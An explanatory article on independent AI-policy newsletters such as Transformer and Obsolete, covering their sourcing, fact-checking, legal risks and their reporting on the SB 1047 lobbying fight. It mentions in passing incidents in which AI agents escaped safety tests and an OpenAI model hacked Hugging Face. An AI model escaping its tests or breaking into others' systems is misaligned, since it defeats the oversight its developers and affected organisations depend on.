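# Independent AI-policy newsletters that report on frontier labs

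## What these newsletters are and who runs them

Independent AI-policy newsletters are small publications, delivered by email and archived on the web, about the companies that build advanced AI and the governments that try to regulate them. Most summarise or comment on other people's reporting, but a few do their own. Two that do are Transformer, which Shakeel Hashim edits from London with a staff of six, and Obsolete, which the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely writes alone from Brooklyn. Since 2024 they have published original stories about OpenAI's effort to shed nonprofit control, the campaign against SB 1047 (a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models), AI companies' safety promises and the industry's political spending.

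Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is the loose group of researchers, advocates and donors who work on reducing severe risks from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Effective altruist donors fund much AI safety work. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to reshape society radically. People disagree about whether it is coming soon, but both newsletters were founded on the view that journalists should take the possibility seriously.

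### What counts as original reporting

Original reporting means publishing facts that the writer obtained first-hand, from documents, records or interviews. Casey Newton, who runs the tech newsletter Platformer, made a similar distinction in April 2026, when he divided its work into original reporting, news analysis and link aggregation. He said that after getting a good tip, he has to make phone calls to verify it, meet people in person and look for sources he does not yet have. Reprinting a press release involves none of this. An employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit that funds AI reporters and publishes Transformer, writes in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* that press releases inevitably favour whoever issues them.

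Several newsletters covered Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by people in the AI industry, and their coverage shows how they differ. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. When Leading the Future launched in 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, summarised the news in AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, covering the amount of money, the backers and the earlier super PAC the group copied. The piece is a digest, which saves the reader time but adds no facts.

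In June 2026 Transformer published *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. An OpenAI employee had told the newsletter about a tense meeting in May, at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. This was original reporting, because Transformer got the account from someone inside the company. Three months later Lovely wrote about the same super PAC in Obsolete. He compared a denial that an OpenAI spokesperson had given to WIRED with an earlier one in the New York Times, and based his argument on both. This was commentary, because it relied on facts that WIRED and the Times had reported.

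But Lovely had also published *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), which was based on a previously unreported OpenAI letter. So the label fits individual articles better than newsletters. It fits a newsletter when such articles appear often enough for readers to expect more. Some newsletters never try to publish them. For example, *Control. Ownership. Perspective* (August 2026), by Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew three lessons from incidents that were already public, in which AI agents had escaped their safety tests.

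Trade publications, which serve people who work in an industry, are harder to separate from these newsletters because many of them also do a lot of reporting. The Information, which covers technology companies, has a newsroom and sells some of its newsletters only to subscribers, including one on batteries and electric vehicles. Roush's *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter* (2026), published on a site for business journalists, is a small example of the genre. Transformer is instead written for people who make decisions about AI, both in government and at companies. Many of those people work at the labs, so the boundary is blurry, and size distinguishes the two kinds of publication about as well as purpose does.

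### Why there was room for them

Hashim explained the gap in AI coverage to Daniel Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview from January 2025. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal all had AI reporters by then, which was more than Hashim would have predicted a couple of years earlier. But the AI reporters he talked to wanted to do far more than they had time for. He mainly blamed journalism's poor finances, and then how fast the subject moves, since an editor needs time to build an AI desk. When Filan asked why AI had no equivalent of the newsletters that pig farmers get, Hashim guessed that the general tech press fills that role, and that technology had become so important that ordinary news desks absorbed it, as they do politics.

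The other part was disbelief. People in the industry thought AI that could do nearly everything a human can was possible and perhaps close. Most journalists, in Hashim's experience, did not buy it, and many took talk of timelines for marketing. He called the scepticism justified, because technologists have often promised to change the world and failed to. His complaint was narrower: reporters could treat the claim as a hypothetical and ask what it would mean for the economy or for politics if it were true. Instead they tended to write it up as a curious belief that some interesting people hold. (Filan offered an example, the lack of any column on whether Harris or Trump would handle AI catastrophe better. One appeared a few days after they recorded.)

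Hashim's point about money looks sound. He gave no figures, and he was then grants director at the Tarbell Center, whose remedy for the problem is grants. But Newton, who has no such stake, describes the same shortage, writing in Platformer that there is less tech journalism overall after half a decade of layoffs and closures. Hashim's point about disbelief rests on his impression of his colleagues and is now dated. By August 2026 TIME was running an article by Lovely on what an OpenAI model's hack of the company Hugging Face implied about AI's risks, and the press list on Lovely's site for *Obsolete* includes a September piece from the Guardian's opinion pages that calls for shutting AI down. These are opinion pieces, though, so they are better evidence about what editors will print than about what news reporters believe.

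### Transformer

Transformer began as a private weekly email in which Hashim summarised AI news for a few hundred people who worked on AI in government, academia and nonprofits. After about a year, in 2024, he opened it to everyone. In the Transformer launch post he described it as a quick, comprehensive digest for policymakers with a focus on AI safety, plus "the occasional news article and opinion piece". He launched it with four articles: one on Meta's AI lobbyists, one on racist and sexist statements by Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, a short look at safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI, and an opinion piece. Hashim also told readers that he favoured regulating AI and would not hide his opinions for the sake of "objectivity".

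Transformer took a while to make original reporting a separate job. When Hashim advertised for a managing editor and a reporter in April 2025, he divided the coverage into the weekly newsletter, fast analysis and opinion, and features and explainers. He mentioned exclusives with pride but didn't give them a category. The reporter's job was open to people with no journalism experience, and the first duty listed was writing most of the weekly newsletter. About seven months later, Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter* asked for three years on a policy beat and a record of scoops.

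In between came a relaunch. In September 2025 Hashim announced in Transformer that the "(mostly) one-person" weekly would become a team, with more reported features, freelance contributors and a section for outside opinion. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*, that December, he counted a newsroom of three. Veronica Irwin joined in early 2026, and a head of audience, the first post outside editorial work, followed later in the year. By October 2026 the Transformer staff page showed these six people:

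| Name | Job | Earlier employers |
|---|---|---|
| Shakeel Hashim | Editor | The Economist, Protocol, Finimize; Centre for Effective Altruism (head of communications) |
| Jasper Jackson | Managing editor | Bureau of Investigative Journalism, New Statesman, Guardian |
| Veronica Irwin | Senior policy reporter | Unchained, Brogan Law, Project Glitch, Forbes, Protocol, San Francisco Examiner |
| Celia Ford | Reporter | Fellowships at Vox and WIRED, after a neuroscience PhD |
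| Jamie Condliffe | Opinion editor | Sifted, Protocol, New York Times |
| Oliver Kemp | Head of audience | Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Iliffe Media |

Only two of the six people at Transformer, Irwin and Ford, have the title of reporter. On the newsletter's home page in mid-March 2026, every staff byline was theirs or Hashim's, and freelancers such as James Ball and Alys Key had written much of the rest. The Tarbell Center houses the newsletter, and the foundation Coefficient Giving pays for most of it.

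The site has sections for policy, industry, capabilities and risks, society, and opinion, and a campaign finance tracker. The weekly briefing is still largely a digest. An issue from August 2026, *Think people hate AI now?*, opens with a few one-line items under "Need to Know" and then covers one subject at greater length. The site also publishes exclusives. In late 2025, for instance, Hashim reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had hired Adam Beaumont, formerly the AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. He listed the story in *The AI midterms have already begun*. The directory Reletter counted 248 issues by mid-2026, all free to read.

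Transformer's audience is small, and the published figures conflict. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry and featured in a Transformer article, credited the newsletter with over 13,000 subscribers on 2 December 2025. Four months later, in Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, Hashim put the number at over 11,000 and described it as growth. Hashim's figure is more reliable, since the editor can see the list and had every reason to make it sound large. AIWI may have counted followers on Substack, which hosts the newsletter, as well as subscribers. The April 2025 ad had set a goal of 40,000 within a year, and Transformer reached little more than a quarter of that. The goal for the end of 2026 was 20,000.

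Hashim would probably answer that it matters who the readers are. According to the job ads, they include senior officials in the US and UK governments and leaders at every major AI company. Outsiders can't check this, but a newsletter for policymakers could be useful with a subscriber list of that size if the right few hundred people open it.

### Obsolete

Lovely describes Obsolete as a publication about the political economy of AI. The name refers to his view that the frontier labs are trying to make humanity obsolete. He has written for outlets including the New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, The Verge and The Nation, and he uses the newsletter for reporting that he doesn't publish there. He and Hashim have also worked together on a story about claims made by opponents of SB 1047.

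Lovely lists eleven pieces in the site's *Original reporting* section, dated from 23 October 2024 to 25 July 2025. Seven are about OpenAI, starting with the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led its work on readiness for human-level AI, and going on to Elon Musk's bid for control of the company and the fight over its nonprofit structure. Two are about Anthropic. Five of the eleven appeared within about five weeks in April and May 2025.

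The heading is a little broader than the definition above. It includes a December 2024 piece on whether Big Tech invented the AI doomsday story, which is billed as a close reading of tech leaders' public statements and is therefore analysis. Reletter's directory page for *Obsolete* listed 71 issues by the spring of 2026, so even if all eleven pieces count as original reporting, they make up fewer than one in six.

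Obsolete then mostly stopped publishing while Lovely finished a book. He broke off from what he called "frantic book writing" in October 2025 to cover the end of OpenAI's restructuring, and in December he posted a link to an article elsewhere. The next post, in April 2026, opened with an apology for being away. In *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026), Lovely wrote that it had been painful to sit out most of the public debate for six months. No editor could assign the beat to someone else, so his absence halted the reporting during an eventful stretch for the companies he covered.

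OR Books and Nation Books published Lovely's 384-page book *Obsolete* (2026) on 29 September, though Lovely had first planned to release it in June. *Obsolete* draws on hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and industry insiders, and argues that people should stop trying to build machines that replace human labour. Going by its archive, Lovely's newsletter has shifted mainly to argument since April 2026, with posts such as "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence". None of the posts since then carries the "Exclusive" label that he used twice in May 2025.

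Readers may be encouraging him to go that way. The exclusive about Anthropic's safety commitments drew 15 likes on Substack, while a polemic against the AI critic Ed Zitron in June 2026 drew 131. On Transformer's home page in March 2026, an essay about the left and AI had 299 likes and Irwin's report on rival polls in a congressional race had 5. Likes are a poor measure of what officials or other reporters do with a story, but a writer can see them by the next morning.

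### Which other newsletters qualify

Newton's Platformer does its own reporting on the labs. It reported, for example, that OpenAI shut down its mission alignment team. Newton covers tech platforms in general, and until 2026 the newsletter was mostly analysis. In April 2026 he cut the free edition to one column a week because he had built an AI system that finds interesting stories about as well as he does, and he expected his readers to have one soon. If he is right, digests will lose their value first, and newsletters that grew out of a digest, like Transformer, have good reason to do more reporting.

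Understanding AI qualifies more narrowly, because it mainly explains events and readers rarely come to it to learn of them first. Timothy B. Lee started it after writing for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, according to *About Timothy B. Lee*. He now has a second reporter, Kai Williams, whom the Tarbell Center supports. The newsletter has over 390,000 subscribers, about 35 times as many as Transformer. Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi* praises its original reporting on AI companies, though Lee occasionally writes for Reason. In the summer of 2026, its headlines were about an OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, another that beat top human programmers in a contest, and the government's hold on a new model.

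Brian Merchant's Blood in the Machine, which comes out twice a week according to Reletter, publishes first-hand reporting, but mostly not about what happens inside the labs or between the labs and lawmakers. Its reporting concerns what employers do with AI. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, according to Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026). Many issues are also commentary. Merchant's *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) is a conversation with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and it followed an issue in which he picked apart a Glassdoor report on workers' growing dislike of AI.

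## Finding and checking a story with a very small staff

Newsletters that do original reporting have to check it with very few people. None of Transformer's six staff has the title of fact-checker or lawyer, and Lovely has no staff. Transformer publishes its *Editorial standards and ethics*, so anyone can hold the newsletter to its own rules. A story starts with a tip, and the reporter then looks for a document or a second source to support it. The reporter also agrees with each source on what can be printed and asks someone who knows the subject to check the technical parts. Anyone the story criticises gets a chance to respond before it runs, and the newsletter publishes any corrections afterwards.

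### Tips and how to check them

People who know what happens inside a lab often work there and may risk their jobs by talking to reporters. Transformer lists contacts on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for its two reporters, its managing editor and Hashim. It tells sources never to use a work device for messages they want to hide from an employer. It grants anonymity when it sees a good reason, such as fear of retaliation.

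The rules give much less detail on how reporters verify tips. Transformer refers to a "rigorous fact-checking and editing process" without describing it. It has no published requirement for a second source or published procedure for authenticating documents.

Newton describes well what checking a story involves in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, from January 2026. An anonymous Reddit user, posing as an engineer at a food delivery app, had written that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from the most desperate. Newton contacted the user to ask for proof of employment and received a photo of an Uber Eats badge. He then asked for documents, and the next morning the user sent an 18-page technical paper, marked confidential and full of charts and formulas.

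The paper fooled Newton at first. The source then mentioned that other reporters had it too, and asked when he would publish. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it, and the source had nobody to suggest. Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images made by Google's AI, and it found one. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the paper for Newton, pointed out mistakes, and explained that companies don't set out sinister plans in writing like that.

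Newton avoided being fooled by asking who the source was and who else could confirm the story, not by reading the document himself. He wrote that for most of his career, a long technical paper would have seemed credible partly because it took so long to produce, but that AI can now produce one in minutes. Newsletters about frontier labs seem especially vulnerable to fake documents, since real internal lab documents are also dense and hard for an outsider to judge.

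A very small staff makes expert readers more valuable. Transformer's reporters sometimes go back to sources to check technical details, but they accept only factual changes and never send drafts to people quoted in the article. This stops sources from lobbying over the framing, but it also means that an expert source sees only part of the article and can't catch mistakes elsewhere in it.

### Terms with sources

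Every conversation with Transformer is on the record, meaning the reporter can quote the source by name, unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. "On background" means the reporter can quote the source but not name them, and the two agree on a description such as "a former OpenAI employee". "Off the record" means the reporter can't quote the source and can use the information only after getting it separately from someone else. If a source asks for either after talking, the reporter may agree but doesn't have to.

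Spelling out these terms is useful because not all newsrooms use them the same way, and many sources have never dealt with a reporter. Transformer also promises never to describe a public relations person as "a source familiar". This helps on this beat because a company could otherwise plant its own line in a story and make it look like a leak.

Transformer doesn't let sources approve their quotes before publication, but it will talk to someone off the record and discuss afterwards which parts they would like to put on the record. For a cautious source, this is much the same as quote approval, except that the reporter has to agree to it before the conversation starts.

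### Replies, corrections and AI tools

Transformer promises that when it criticises a person or company, it will always put the claims to them before publication and reflect their response fairly. It sets no minimum time for an answer, so an hour's notice would technically comply. Readers have to judge from the article whether the subject had a real chance to reply.

Transformer marks updates and corrections to its stories and says what each correction changed, except for small fixes such as typos. If a significant error went out in an email newsletter, it repeats the correction in a later edition. It has been less careful about marking changes to the page that sets out these rules. The page is still dated 8 September 2025, but it has been edited since. It refers to the newsletter's main funder as Coefficient Giving, a name the foundation took later that year, and lists a Signal contact for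 Irwin, who joined in 2026. A reader can't tell whether any of the rules also changed.

Staff may use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, as long as the results go through the same checks as other work. Drafting is probably the riskiest of these uses. Columbia Journalism Review described a New York Times correction to a story about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. An AI tool had summarised the views of the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, and presented the summary as a quotation, which the paper printed. An editor who only reads the draft won't notice such a mistake, because the quotation looks real. Someone has to check it against the speech or recording, and a small newsletter may have nobody free to do that.

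### Working without a newsroom

Obsolete publishes no equivalent rules. Lovely uses its About page to disclose a grant and state that he has complete editorial independence, but not to explain how he treats sources, checks facts, corrects mistakes or uses AI.

His articles are better evidence of how he works. For Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, he put his criticism to Anthropic. He quoted its spokesperson's disagreement and noted that the company hadn't answered a follow-up question before publication. He credited an editor, Sid Mahanta, at the end. After publication, he added another response from Anthropic, clarified where the company had disclosed the change he had written about, and flagged both additions at the top.

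On that occasion Lovely did much of what Transformer's rules require. But he was writing on the day Anthropic released the model, and the clarification concerned a document already on the company's website. A commenter below the article pressed for a similar clarification. Someone who knew Anthropic's policies well might have caught the problem before publication. Subscribers who read the email before the clarification saw the less accurate version.

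Without written rules, a source also has to ask Lovely what "off the record" means to him, and a reader can't tell whether he always asks for a reply or only did so for the articles that include one. This would be easy to fix, since the Institute for Nonprofit News' *Sample Ethics Policies & Language* collects model policies, including several on corrections, that a writer working alone could adapt.

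### What an exclusive costs

Time is the biggest constraint. In April 2026 Newton wrote in Platformer that a great tip had just made him feel something closer to dread than excitement, because he couldn't see when he would do the work. Writing a daily column had left him time to make sense of the news but not to investigate. Since September 2025 he had taken occasional days off from the column to report, but this hadn't been enough. He wanted to leave his desk for several hours at a time and to work on a story for days or even weeks.

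Newton therefore stopped promising three columns a week and dropped the long list of links that ended each one. Paying subscribers now get a reporter's notebook on Thursdays, plus other stories when he has them. Newton admitted the change was "somewhat terrifying", but his subscribers had told him they were paying for quality, not quantity. Transformer can't drop its schedule as easily because it publishes a weekly briefing. Lovely has no digest to produce, but exclusives compete for his time with his freelance articles and, until recently, his book.

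Newton doesn't say how many hours a story takes. Any such figure would have to include the stories that fail checking, which readers rarely see. The delivery hoax took up part of a weekend, and he could write a column about it only because the forgery was interesting in itself. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, told him that time spent on a made-up story takes away from real leads.

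### Legal exposure

A libel suit can cost far more than the reporting did. In the US, a public figure suing for libel has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. Asking the subject of a story for a reply before publishing therefore helps in court as well. When OneTaste sued Netflix over a documentary, the judges noted extensive efforts to interview the company and get its comments, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. They found no evidence that Netflix had deliberately avoided checking the allegations. English law is harder on publishers, because one who defends a statement as true has to prove it.

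Newsletter writers can win lawsuits over their reporting, but it takes time and money. In 2024, a former CIA official sued Jeff Stein, who edits the newsletter SpyTalk, for $1 million over a report that the official had been "effectively fired" from a post at the agency. A federal judge in Virginia dismissed the case in July 2026. Stein had contacted Substack's founders, who offered him two lawyers. He estimates that the company spent tens of thousands of dollars on his defence, according to Axios' *Substack scores legal win* (2026).

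Jack Poulson's case is closer to reporting on labs, because it concerned a confidential document. In 2023 Poulson published a police report in his newsletter about the arrest of Maury Blackman on suspicion of domestic violence. Blackman was the chief executive of a data company with US military contracts. Prosecutors hadn't charged him, and a court had sealed the record. A San Francisco city attorney told Poulson to remove the details, and Blackman sued him for $25 million, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

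A trial judge struck out the suit in February 2025 under California's anti-SLAPP law, which gives defendants a quick way to end meritless suits over protected speech. The California Court of Appeal agreed in *Blackman v. Substack* (2026), holding that the First Amendment protects someone who lawfully obtains and publishes truthful information of public significance, even if a statute had sealed it. This is encouraging for newsletters that receive leaks. However, the police had released the report to a third party without restriction before an anonymous source sent it to Poulson, while a memo from inside a lab is more likely to come from an employee who has promised to keep it secret.

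Poulson had lawyers from EFF, a digital rights nonprofit. According to the minutes of the fee hearing in *John Doe vs. Substack, Inc., a Delaware Corporation et al* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2025), the judge awarded about $145,000 in fees to Poulson, $211,000 to Substack and $40,000 to Poulson's nonprofit, Tech Inquiry. The full cost was higher, because the judge counted only work connected with the anti-SLAPP motions. Substack claimed 592.5 hours of its lawyers' time, and the judge allowed 250. California's anti-SLAPP law also gives less protection in federal court, where a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately (Meyers, 2026, *Gopher Media and the withering of anti-SLAPP in federal court*).

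Few newsletters could pay such bills themselves. Substack's Defender programme pays an outside lawyer, up to an agreed sum, to review a story before publication or answer a legal threat. Applicants must live in one of 14 countries, including the US and the UK, and have published in the previous 30 days. They normally need at least fifty paying subscribers, though Substack makes exceptions. Transformer is free to read and may not have fifty. Obsolete published nothing between December 2025 and April 2026, so it couldn't have met the 30-day condition in March.

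Substack decides which writers and cases its Defender program supports, and warns that the program doesn't replace insurance. Nieman Lab reports that Substack's competitor Beehiiv offers the journalists in its Media Collective legal review before publication and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims over published work.

A court may also order the writer to name confidential sources. Most states have shield laws that protect reporters, but they define a journalist differently, and there is no federal shield law, as Substack points out in a guide for writers. The judges in Poulson's case recognised his newsletter as a qualifying news publication, according to *California court protects journalist's reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case* (Gougherty, 2026).

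AI companies use legal threats against critics. One sent a cease-and-desist letter to the whistleblower group AIWI while the group was campaigning for companies to publish their policies. Such a letter costs little to send, and a writer without a lawyer may drop a story to avoid a legal dispute.

### How readers can spot weak reporting

A story that depends on one anonymous source is the hardest for a reader to judge. Readers can test such a story against News From The States' *Ethics Policy*, which requires reporters to explain in the story why they can't name the source and how they verified the information, preferably with several sources. The source must supply specific facts, not speculation. If an article attributes its main claim to "a person familiar with the matter" and explains nothing more, readers should treat the claim as unconfirmed, however good the newsletter's record is.

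Readers can more easily see whether the writer asked for a reply. A critical article should include the company's answer or note that it didn't give one, and the answer should address the accusation. A general comment about how seriously the company takes safety may mean that the reporter asked a vague question or that the company avoided a precise one. Transformer's rules require reporters to ask for a reply but don't require them to mention in the article that they asked, so when an article has neither an answer nor such a note, readers can't tell whether the company had a chance to respond.

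The word "exclusive" needs checking too, since a writer can put it on a story about a public document. Lovely's article on Anthropic had that label, and it was based largely on public policies on the company's website and the spokesperson's replies to him. Such a story can still be new if nobody else has compared the documents. Readers can follow the links to find the source of the central fact and, if it is a public page, check whether the writer read it correctly.

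## Reporting the lobbying against SB 1047 from public records

Much of the fight over a bill is recorded in public documents, such as drafts of the text, committee reports and letters to lawmakers. In the summer of 2024, Hashim and Lovely used these to report on the campaign against SB 1047. Readers can check their reporting against the same documents, which they can rarely do with a story from a source inside a lab.

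### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to "covered models", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the first threshold, according to a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

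Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft before training it, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan showing how it would take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a weapon such as a biological one, or at least $500 million of damage from an event such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

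Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times, so whether a statement about it was true often depends on when it was made. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August (FastDemocracy, 2024). By then lawmakers had weakened it. The biggest change, which Anthropic had requested, stopped California's attorney general from suing a company over poor safety practices unless critical harm had happened or was imminent (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024).

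Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Astral Codex Ten, a blog that openly backed the bill, quotes his veto message and calls this argument baffling, since the bill's opponents had spent months demanding that it exempt smaller models.

### Who was lobbying against it

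Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* came out in the summer of 2024, after the bill cleared the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 2 July. It opens with campaigns by two investors. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, had set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had organised a letter from founders claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Both presented themselves as defending small companies against a bill that would protect the market leaders from competition.

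Transformer checked the claim that the bill would benefit the market leaders against the Judiciary Committee's list of positions. Google was opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill, Meta had expressed "concerns" and IBM was fully opposed. No Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Transformer added that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, so neither was representing only small companies.

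The article also stated that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were each either lobbying against the bill directly or members of a group that was, such as TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association or the Chamber of Progress. All three groups appear in the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June list of opponents, but no lab does. Looking up the memberships was useful because the list alone does not show the labs' connection to the opposition.

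But membership in a group is weak evidence of what a company wants. Transformer acknowledged in a parenthesis that a member doesn't necessarily support all of a group's positions. Microsoft, for example, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that it hadn't taken a position on the bill. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in The Nation, quoted a Microsoft lobbyist who described the company as officially neutral, though it preferred a national law.

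Anthropic is an even clearer exception. It asked for extensive changes in a "support if amended" letter, and Astral Codex Ten counts it as a supporter of the final bill. The next year, Anthropic backed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. Lovely had listed Anthropic as a member of TechNet, which opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it.

The inference was more accurate for OpenAI, which had no public position when Transformer published but came out against the bill in August. Google and Meta were already on record against it. For Amazon and Apple, Transformer's only evidence was their memberships. So three of the seven companies publicly opposed the bill, and the headline's "trying to kill" was too strong for at least Microsoft and Anthropic.

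The investors' story about market leaders is still doubtful, because Transformer only had to show that those companies had not supported the bill. The trade groups' arguments add to the doubt. The Chamber of Progress told lawmakers that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players", an odd complaint from a group that Transformer had linked to those players. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition of trade groups, cited the voluntary safety commitments that many members had made to the White House as a reason to vote no, regardless of what each lab thought of the bill.

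Lobbying registrations would have been better evidence than memberships, because a company has to hire a lobbyist to work on a particular bill. Ghaffary (2024) reported in late August that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. But a registration doesn't show which changes a company wants. Lovely came closer to showing this in The Nation by asking the companies and setting out their positions one by one.

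Transformer's article ended with a claim that 77% of Californians supported the bill, but didn't name the pollster or give the question. Support depended heavily on the wording. When people on both sides later agreed on a neutral question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Four disputed claims and the bill's text

In *Lies and deception*, Hashim and Lovely turned from who opposed the bill to what the opponents were telling people. They published it between the August amendments and the veto, and accused Andreessen Horowitz of "misleading claims and outright lies". The table compares the main disputed claims with the bill as it stood in July, during the campaign, and with the final version.

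| Claim by opponents | Bill in July 2024 | Final bill | Does the rebuttal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that their models can't be dangerous | "Reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than certainty | Reasonable care | Yes, apart from an error about earlier drafts |
| The shutdown duty would kill open-source AI | Applied to "a covered model", and to derivatives the developer controlled | Applied only to models and derivatives the developer controlled | Partly |
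| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury, for knowingly false certifications | No perjury clause | Yes |
| The bill would burden startups | $100 million minimum for training, none for fine-tuning | $10 million minimum for fine-tuning added | Mostly |

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazards the bill listed. Hashim and Lovely replied that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", and that it expressly defined this as less than full certainty. The bill did define it that way, but "only ever" is wrong. The California Legislature's June text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that until 5 June, a developer that wanted an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The definition of reasonable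 assurance was also added that day.

Even the older wording asked for much less than proof, and a developer that couldn't meet it would have had to follow the safety rules, not abandon the model. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's own lawyer quoted the line about certainty and complained that the bill didn't explain what fell short of it (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). That complaint about vagueness is fair, but it contradicts the claim that the bill demands certainty.

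Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, and its developer can't shut down other people's copies. If SB 1047 had required developers to shut down those copies, releasing an open-source model would have been illegal. Hashim and Lovely answered this concern by quoting Wiener, who explained that the bill had never required developers to keep control of derivative models no longer in their possession.

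This is right about derivatives, but the objection was also about the original model. In July, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model", without saying who controlled it, and separately as stopping all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed to this difference. The bill's defenders could reply that it counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy should have been exempt. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also assured the open-source community that downloaded models wouldn't contain a kill switch. But the text was muddled enough that lawmakers added "controlled by a developer" to the first part in August. Brookings, which treated the other three claims as misrepresentations, called this one "more ambiguous".

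Open-source developers also had a worry unrelated to the switch. Meta argued that companies would release fewer open models because they feared being held responsible for what others did with them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Brookings accepted that the bill could make some releases harder. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that a company that released a dangerous one hadn't taken reasonable care. Hashim and Lovely didn't discuss this.

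**Jail.** Y Combinator's version of the claim was false. In July the bill required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with it, and to describe the critical harms its model might cause. Perjury in California requires stating as true something you know is false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse wouldn't be perjury. Andreessen Horowitz replied that officers would have to make judgment calls about uncertain risks under threat of prosecution, and that startups would pay lawyers to list every conceivable danger. This argument about cost and caution is much more reasonable than the one in Y Combinator's letter. In August lawmakers replaced the perjury certification with an ordinary statement of compliance, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show.

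Hashim and Lovely were less careful with Andreessen Horowitz's milder claim that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability". They objected that "this liability" applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. That was true of the criminal liability, but the civil liability was much broader. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, without having to show that anyone had lied.

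**Startups.** Hashim and Lovely argued that models costing more than $100 million to train are "hardly the domain of small companies". Andreessen Horowitz offered several replies, most of which fail. It pointed out that many AI startups have raised over $100 million, but the threshold was the computing cost of training a single model. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would have to comply, but Brookings attributed this claim to a misreading of how the bill defined a developer. It also said that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but that threshold didn't apply to the ones it named, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, because they weren't fine-tuned versions of covered models.

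One reply had some merit. In July the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and from 2027 a new state agency could have changed the computing-power threshold. The agency couldn't change the $100 million threshold for new models, but a company fine-tuning someone else's model had no such protection until lawmakers added a $10 million minimum in August.

### Where "lies" goes too far

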